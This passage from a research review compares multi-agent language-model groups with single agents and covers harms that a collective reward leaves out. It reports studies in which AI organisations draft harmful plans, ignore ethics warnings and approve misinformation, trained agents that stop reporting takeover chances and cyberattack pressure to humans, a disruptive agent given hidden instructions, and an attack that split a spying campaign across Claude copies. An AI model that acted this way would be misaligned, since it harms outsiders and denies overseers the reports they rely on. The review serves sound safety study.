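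He and colleagues tested three methods with 9-billion-parameter agents: a debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that delegates subtasks. They used six benchmarks on which every agent saw the whole task, including science questions, long documents and software repair. None of the three methods beat the vote on any benchmark. Four 27-billion-parameter agents scored 90.9% with a message board and 89.9% with a debate on a set of graduate-level science questions, but neither result was reliably better than one agent's. One arrangement beat the vote, but it used a 27-billion-parameter reviewer to choose among the smaller agents' answers, so the gain may come from the stronger reviewer.

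Theory gives a reason to expect such results. If all agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add any evidence about the right answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from the same principle that one agent uses a fixed number of thinking tokens more efficiently, provided it makes full use of what it reads. In their tests with three model families, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require joining several facts. But real models often miss what their evidence implies, and another agent's message might help them notice it. More attempts or longer thinking might help too, so only an experiment can show which is the better use of the tokens.

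Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on 250 exam questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five agents that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for debate's advantage over voting runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so a small gain remains possible. All five debaters agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

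In a simple model, this kind of conformity does harm when agents are already accurate enough. Suppose that in each round of debate a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy *p* then changes by (1 − p)a − pb, which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 50% gain 5 points from a round, while agents that start at 80% lose 4. Real agents are probably more likely to switch when more colleagues disagree with them, which the model ignores. Still, it fits the main finding of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), as Zarov and colleagues summarise it, that the benefit of coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the benefit levels off at a single-agent accuracy of about 45%.

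Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of groups of language-model agents. In 123 comparisons where a group had beaten a single answer, the study also reported a result for several independent answers. The group's advantage disappeared against the independent answers in 53 of these comparisons, but most of those 53 advantages had been small enough to be chance. Across all comparisons with independent answers or a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed to question claims about groups, however, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often groups help in general.

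### When members hold different facts

The results change when no agent has all the evidence. HiddenBench consists of 65 decisions with three options each. The facts that all four agents see favour a wrong option, while their private facts together favour the right one. He and colleagues obtained these results with 27-billion-parameter agents:

| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | Pass@n at that cost |
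|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| All private facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

The last three methods reach level 3. With the message board and the two-round debate, agents mostly shared conclusions they had drawn from only some of the facts, and other agents adopted them. Comments attached to a complete set of facts sometimes misled even an agent that had read all the facts. Sending only facts gave more accurate results and used fewer resources.

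A single agent that received every fact and the same budget scored 94.2%, almost as high as the best groups. Forwarding facts therefore did little more than make up for splitting them. A designer who can give all the facts to one agent should probably do so. A group is more useful when the facts belong to different owners, the connection between sensors is slow, or there is too much material for one agent to read.

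He and colleagues tested the case where there is too much material for one agent, using DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers are spread over many documents. Each agent could take only 12 actions. Four agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and scored 20.0%. When the designers assigned documents to three readers and had a fourth agent combine the findings, the score was 93.0%, compared with a pass@n of 17.1%. But He and colleagues had selected questions that an agent limited to 12 actions usually gets wrong. The result shows that dividing the reading works better than duplicating it. A useful further test would be to give one agent 48 actions.

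A group can beat independent agents without pooling its facts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the task, with four options and the 8-billion-parameter model, agents with split evidence scored 18.2% after debating, while a vote over 30 independent answers scored 1.0%. The debating agents gained 17 points but still scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Agents whose colleagues' messages came from unrelated questions, as a placebo, scored 24.8%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. When all four colleagues named the misleading option, an agent that also favoured it changed its mind 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with the placebo messages. The independent agents were stuck on the wrong option, and almost any disturbance improved their score. The placebo runs used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't support the idea that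 the content of the messages helped.

### What coordination costs

Agents that organise themselves can use most of their budget doing so. In another of He and colleagues' experiments on HiddenBench, each 27-billion-parameter agent could read only one message but could give another agent its turn to read. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough turns to read everything and then acted as a hub.

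| Four agents that can each read one message | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers of reading turns | 49.6% | 20.3 |
| Transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 |
| Transfers allowed, with a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 |
| Hub chosen by the designers | 86.3% | 11.3 |
| Instructions the model wrote beforehand | 87.9% | 9.2 |

The last row covers 56 of the 65 tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The groups with a planning round used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly to negotiate transfers and otherwise to wait for the hub. The model's own instructions described the same kind of hub, so the extra tokens went to working out an arrangement the model could have written down in advance. Smaller models and models from two other families rarely formed hubs.

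Training can also reduce these costs. When He and colleagues repeatedly trained 9-billion-parameter agents on their own checked messages, the group rose from level 2 to level 3 on similar tasks, and its cost fell from that of 13.9 independent agents to that of 7.9.

### Avalon-M1's accuracy and speed

Zarov and colleagues compared their trained organisation, a CEO with up to eight specialists, with three alternatives that use the same model. The first was a single agent working normally. The second was a single agent that couldn't submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the third, eight agents worked separately, then the model read all eight attempts and selected one. The table gives scores in per cent.

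| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same tokens | Eight apart, with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (searching for facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

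On the proofs, the organisation scored 15.2 points higher than one agent working normally, but only 0.2 points higher than one agent given the same number of tokens. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, letting the single agent think for longer recovered about four fifths of the total gain. The eight separate agents averaged less than a point below the organisation. They did better than the organisation at searching, where at least one of the eight attempts often succeeds and the selector can recognise it. The organisation did better on professional work, which agents can divide among themselves.

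Smaller organisations did even better on the proofs, scoring 43.7% with up to two specialists and 45.2% with up to four. If they used fewer tokens than the large organisation, as seems likely, their lead over the single agent with extra tokens comes from organisation. But choosing the best of several team sizes after seeing the scores favours a size that scored well by chance. Zarov and colleagues avoid this in their main results by always using the eight-specialist version.

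The organisation's clearest advantage is speed. Zarov and colleagues measure it as *derived latency*, the latest time on any agent's calculated clock, which includes time spent reading and waiting for tools. On 12 benchmarks, the organisation reached a similar average score in about a third of the time taken by the single agent with extra tokens and just over half the time taken by the separate agents. A proof took it 48 minutes instead of 132. The separate agents are slower because the selector has to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight. On health questions that take less than three minutes, however, the organisation needed three times as long as one agent, because hiring and planning took up most of the time. The clock leaves out delays from busy servers, so the saving in practice depends on having enough hardware to run all the agents at once.

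On EdgeBench, where projects have a 12-hour limit, the single agent led for about the first 0.4 hours. Organisations with up to two and up to four specialists then overtook it, finishing at 19.2% and 19.8% compared with the single agent's 18.5%. The eight-specialist organisation finished at 18.1%. These gaps are too small to show which size is best.

The single agent may be a weak baseline, since about 90% of the training tokens came from teams. But training for teamwork does seem to matter. Two other models that hadn't trained in this arrangement scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower as organisations than as single agents, perhaps because its tools were unfamiliar to them.

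### How many agents to add

Adding agents can make a group perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls, while token use grows with the square of that number. In logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. On factual questions, accuracy also fell at first, but larger groups sometimes recovered part of the loss.

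Identical agents make many of the same mistakes, which limits what each new one can add. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics makes N agents equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating a similar figure from a small pilot before running a large group. Its scaling law has a parameter β that is close to zero when there is a hard ceiling and positive when extra agents keep adding independent evidence.

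Varying the agents is one way to raise this ceiling. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups with different models and personas outperformed larger groups of identical agents using the same total number of calls. But variety alone may not be enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with Qwen, another small model, the correlation between correct answers fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

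Sharing work is most useful when something outside the group can check it. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, dividing each proof into smaller goals and sharing their progress. With the same number of model calls, one such group did better than two independent copies for budgets up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that work through the problem in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls. A mistaken message can waste another agent's time in this setting, but it can't make an invalid proof pass the check.

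The largest groups often aren't compared with a single agent. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to produce its Navier–Stokes proof and didn't try the problem with a single agent. The project shows what a very large group can produce, but not how much of that came from the agents working together.

### Field trials of wind farms

Wind farms avoid the problem of extra computation because both ways of controlling the farm use the same turbines. But a farm can only be run one way at a time, and the wind changes from hour to hour. Howland and colleagues alternated between the two controllers every 2.5 hours, which exposed both to a similar mixture of weather.

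Detecting a small gain takes a long trial. Suppose output varies by 20% from one 2.5-hour period to the next because of the weather. For a 1% gain to be twice its standard error, each controller would need 3,200 periods, or about 333 days. If comparing only periods with similar wind speeds and directions cuts the variation to 5%, each controller would need about 21 days. Howland and colleagues therefore report the gain separately for different ranges of wind speed and direction. They estimate 95% confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the measurements.

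The measured gains apply only to wind directions in which one turbine's wake reaches another. If those directions supply 30% of a farm's energy, the overall gain of 1.0% would add 0.3% to the farm's yearly output. Steering also has little effect in strong wind, when wakes cause only small losses.

*Expert Elicitation on Wind Farm Control* (2020) describes earlier trials with mixed results. At an onshore row of six turbines, steering produced significant gains at low wind speeds and in directions with heavy wake losses, but the net gain over a year appeared insignificant. A trial at a more complex site with several types of turbine measured both gains and losses. A trial at another commercial farm used a different method, in which upstream turbines take less energy out of the wind to leave more for those behind. Power rose slightly, whereas some wind-tunnel tests of the method had found no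 net gain. Coordinated control therefore seems to help in particular conditions, so its benefit to a farm depends on how often those conditions occur there.

### A checklist for testing a group

For a group of language-model agents, the most useful comparisons are:

1. One agent with all the group's information, the same tools and the whole budget.
2. As many independent agents as the budget pays for, with a majority vote. If the answers are essays or programs that can't be counted as votes, one further call can read them all and write the final answer.
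3. The share of tasks on which at least one of those independent agents succeeds.
4. The same group with its messages replaced by messages of equal length from unrelated tasks.
5. Random guessing, or always giving the same answer.

The researcher should fix the team size before looking at the scores, report tokens and time alongside accuracy, and repeat the runs often enough to estimate the uncertainty. For machines such as turbines, alternating between individual and collective control replaces the first four comparisons, and the researcher should also measure wear.

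Several signs suggest that a reported gain is only extra computation:

- The only baseline is a single answer from a single agent.
- A vote over the members' first answers, before they communicate, does as well as the finished group.
- The report gives the number of agents but not the number of tokens they read and wrote.
- The group had more time, more attempts at running its code, or access to a checker that the single agent lacked.
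- The gain disappears when the single agent has to keep working until it has spent the group's budget.

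## Effects on people and rules outside the collective reward

A group can beat every baseline on the collective reward, G, and still harm people whose losses aren't included in G. Suppose a neighbour owns a third turbine beside the two-turbine farm. When the upstream turbine steers its wake away from the downstream one, the wake hits the neighbour's turbine and reduces its output by 3 units. The farm's output rises from 14 to 15, but the total output of all three turbines falls by 2. This harm comes from cooperation within the farm. If the upstream turbine had maximised only its own output, it would have run at full power and the neighbour would have lost nothing.

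A rule that applies to a whole task can also lose its effect when the task is split among agents. Suppose a bank is forbidden to choose its customers by ethnicity. One agent lists the postcodes where loans earn most, a second writes advertisements, and a third sends them to those postcodes. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the bank may break the rule even though no agent handled data on ethnicity. People can exploit this. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude.

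Sometimes only the combined effect of the systems does harm. Suppose a river can absorb 10 units of waste heat a day, and five power plants release 3 units each. Any three plants could operate safely, but all five together release 15 units. A controller that measures only its own plant's outflow can't detect that the total is too high.

### One agent compared with an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a model that follows its developer's rules when it works alone still follows them in a team. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with organisations of the same model on 12 tasks, and repeated the comparison with five models.

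Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs in which a client wants higher profits or lower costs and the most profitable plan harms people. Each job resembles a real case brought by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, which resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. The organisation's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and simulated their discussion on its own.

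Seven language models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics score measures how well a proposal follows principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so it is narrower than a full moral judgement.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal gets a nearly full ethics score. With all refusals removed, the ethics gap was still 2.27 points.

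In the loan job, for example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and transparent fees instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organisation proposed finding customers in postcodes where households earn less than $45,000, offering them refinancing that prolongs their debts, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

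Language models might simply prefer cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The language models' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, a slightly larger gap in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study didn't measure agreement between raters, and the raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists.

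A program could measure the harm directly in the other two tasks, so they needed no graders. In one, agents built a system that recommends 50 news articles, and the researchers had given misinformation more views on average. In the other, agents built a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The systems built by organisations recommended more misinformation and missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents.

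### How an organisation loses a rule

In one run of the news task, an agent in the organisation wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put articles with the highest priority first and calculated priority as

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

At a confidence of 0.8, the organisation's formula gives an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 a priority of 0.87, and one with a score of 0.1 a priority of 0.31. The single agent multiplied each article's engagement score by 1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk, which would cut the first article's engagement score by 63% and the second's by 7%. Misinformation made up 88% of the organisation's recommendations and 20% of the single agent's. The organisation's formula would suit a queue for fact-checkers, who should see the worst articles first, so the agents may have misunderstood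 one another rather than chosen views over accuracy.

In the consultancy transcripts, agents with narrow jobs, such as web search or financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but others ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. An agent working alone can prevent a harmful proposal by refusing, but if one member of an organisation refuses, the others can finish the proposal without it. Agents also tried to help one another, so they often added a caveat to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it.

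Shen and colleagues drew these explanations from transcripts and didn't test them by removing one cause at a time. But they sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures and connections, and found that connectivity made little difference. If agents mainly lacked information, better-connected organisations should have scored higher on ethics, so the larger problem may be that agents ignore warnings, not that warnings fail to reach them. The study also doesn't report a comparison at equal token budgets, so some of the gap could come from the organisation's extra work. A longer search may find plans that are both more profitable and more harmful.

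The study lists mitigation experiments among its contributions, but it reports none and leaves remedies to future work. The closest evidence on mitigation comes from the software teams, where a colleague had to approve each piece of work. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and then approve the work. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation, although the reviewing agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

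A newer model helped more, but not on every task. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy jobs, the organisations' lead on business value also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same.

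Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not. With GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini's organisations often failed to send correctly formatted emails. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that in some realistic cases a model follows its developer's rules when it works alone but not when it works in an organisation. They built the tasks to put profit and ethics in conflict, so the results don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong.

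### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Training on a collective reward might also change how agents treat human overseers. Zarov and colleagues tested this with Avalon-M1 in three invented scenarios, at ten points between steps 50 and 200 of training. The scenarios draw on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that should have worked separately acted together as a group nobody had designed, and none alerted a human.

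| Situation | Agents that took part in the harm | Reported to humans, step 50 | Reported to humans, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance to take control from a human committee | None | 100% of runs | 7% of runs at most |
| Pressure to sign a doctored safety report | At most 1% | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Pressure from colleagues to join a cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

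In the first and third situations, reporting fell early and stayed low. In the second, it fell to about 37% before recovering, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Most agents still recognised what was wrong, but the share of cyberattack runs in which any agent considered alerting the people in charge fell from at least 97% up to step 180 to 70% at step 200.

The refusals are reassuring, but each situation had only 30 runs at each point in training. No takeovers in 30 runs is compatible with a true takeover rate of almost 10%. If the rate stayed the same throughout training, no takeovers in all 300 runs is compatible with a rate of at most about 1%.

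Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They would need to train a second team with a reward for justified reports and see whether reporting held up. They would also need to train a single agent on the same tasks, because any long training on task scores might reduce reporting. Earlier research they cite found that single agents also report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or when they have other options.

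### Teams with one misaligned member

If one member causes the harm, the others may be able to correct it. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied this in a cooking game where four agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible. In most of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the work while staying cooperative in the chat. It broke its promises, took over other agents' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

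With ordinary monitoring, teams easily noticed the problem, directing a correction at the right agent in 88% to 97% of episodes. Recovery seemed to depend on also stating what was wrong in the same message. Teammates can tell what to fix from "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes", but not from a repeated order to bring tomatoes. Teams sent at least one message identifying both the agent and the problem in 61% of episodes with a promise-breaker, but in only 31% of those with misplaced ingredients, where performance barely recovered. This is a correlation, and problems that are easy to describe may also be easy to fix.

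Heo and colleagues then told the other agents to identify the agent causing a breakdown and confront it directly. The table shows the average number of soups.

| Behaviour of the fourth agent | Ordinary monitoring | Stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

With stronger monitoring, teams made 2.1 more soups when an agent misplaced ingredients but 3 fewer when every agent was cooperative, because agents blamed one another for ordinary delays. If only soups counted, stronger monitoring would be worthwhile only if more than 59% of teams contained an agent that misplaced ingredients. The threshold would be much lower if one bad agent could do serious damage outside the kitchen.

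The experiment covers one game, in which the disruptive agent always had the same job. Its instructions were fixed, so teams recovered by working around it. The disruption also lowered the teams' own score, which warned them of a problem. A team gets no such warning if its misaligned member harms only outsiders. In Shen and colleagues' sample of 90 consultancies, adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

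### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to subtract outsiders' losses from G. In the turbine example, steering then scores 15 − 3 = 12, so the farm goes back to full power, which scores 14. The designer needs data on the neighbour's output and must decide which outsiders count and how to weigh their losses against the group's reward. In the news example, the organisation's list drew 4.1 million views with 44 misinformation articles, while the single agent's drew 2.7 million with 10. The single agent's list scores higher only if the penalty per misinformation article exceeds about 41,000 views, or $4,100 at the task's advertising rate. Any such penalty implies that misinformation is acceptable if it draws enough views.

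A hard limit avoids the need to choose how large a penalty to put in the reward, but something has to enforce it. The news task already required less than 5% misinformation, and both lists broke this limit because it appeared only in the instructions. A program could reject any list above the limit if it had a reliable test for misinformation. A limit also gives the group no reason to do better than it requires.

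Limits on a total are harder to apply, because the total has to be divided among the members. Giving each of the five plants 2 of the river's 10 units is safe, but it wastes capacity on days when one plant needs 1 unit and another needs 3. A coordinator could reassign the units every day, but staying within the river's limit would then depend on that coordinator.

Designers can also make every member responsible for the rules that apply to the whole task. Each agent would receive those rules along with its own part of the work, and could halt the project if it saw a violation. The halt has to be binding, since the consultancy agents' emails were easy to ignore. For example, the software could refuse to release a proposal until a person had dealt with the objection. If each of eight agents wrongly halts 2% of projects, independently of the others, about 15% of projects are wrongly halted.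 Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so fewer projects would be wrongly halted, but all eight agents could miss the same violation. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family for this reason.

Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to people outside the group. As in the contradiction audit, the deduction for false reports would determine how sure an agent has to be before reporting. A lower deduction would lead to more reports and more work for the people who check them.

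Anderson points out that adding a language model to grade the agents' conduct during training can encourage them to hide bad behaviour from the grader if that behaviour still earns a high reward. Similarly, if agents are rewarded for individual contributions, they may claim credit falsely or hide their work so that other agents can't take credit for it.

The whole group needs testing, whichever remedy a designer chooses. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which accept correction individually can form a group that does not accept it. He also notes that the reports developers publish with new models contain hardly any tests of groups. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues conclude that safety results for single agents do not certify that a group is safe.

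A useful test is to give the same tasks to one agent and to the intended group, and measure the harms that G leaves out. Testing four structures, three team sizes and two models on ten tasks, with 15 runs of each combination, takes 3,600 runs. In the consultancy experiments, the choice of model mattered much more than the structure, so a designer with a small budget should prioritise repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

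### Who answers for the outcome

The methods for dividing rewards can also divide blame, but they can give very different answers. If any one of the five plants on the river shuts down, the other four still release 12 units, which is too much, so under the difference reward no plant is to blame. Shapley credit gives each plant a fifth of the blame, because when the plants are added one at a time, the fourth always breaks the limit, and each plant is fourth in a fifth of the possible orders.

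An equal share in causing harm doesn't always mean equal responsibility, which also depends on who knew about the harm and who could have prevented it. In a group, each member may assume that someone else will act. Psychologists have documented this diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent may similarly check its own work less carefully when there is a reviewer.

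List and Pettit's argument for group responsibility fits some of these cases. An organisation can issue a plan that several of its members objected to, so blaming every member would be wrong. But a group of programs owns nothing and can't compensate anyone. In most of the enforcement cases behind the consultancy jobs, a company paid. Volkswagen's settlement over emissions cheating cost it up to $14.7 billion. Individuals can also be held responsible for an organisation's conduct. In the healthcare case, a court sentenced the owner of the facilities to 20 years in prison.

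If a group of agents has one owner, that owner should usually answer for what the group does, because it chose G, receives the gains and can stop the group. The model's developer may share responsibility if it claimed without testing that the model was safe to use in groups, and so may a client who asked for a harmful plan. The owner should name a person in advance who receives the agents' objections and has the authority to halt the work. Otherwise, an agent that finds a problem may have nobody to report it to.

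If the agents have different owners, each owner may have only its own agent's records, leaving nobody able to reconstruct what the group did. The owners should agree beforehand who keeps the full record, who can halt the group and how they will share the cost of any harm. If the damage to the river costs €100,000, each plant's owner would pay €20,000 under Shapley credit and nothing under a rule based on difference rewards. The agreement could also reduce the share of any owner who passed on a warning in time, to give all of them a reason to do so.
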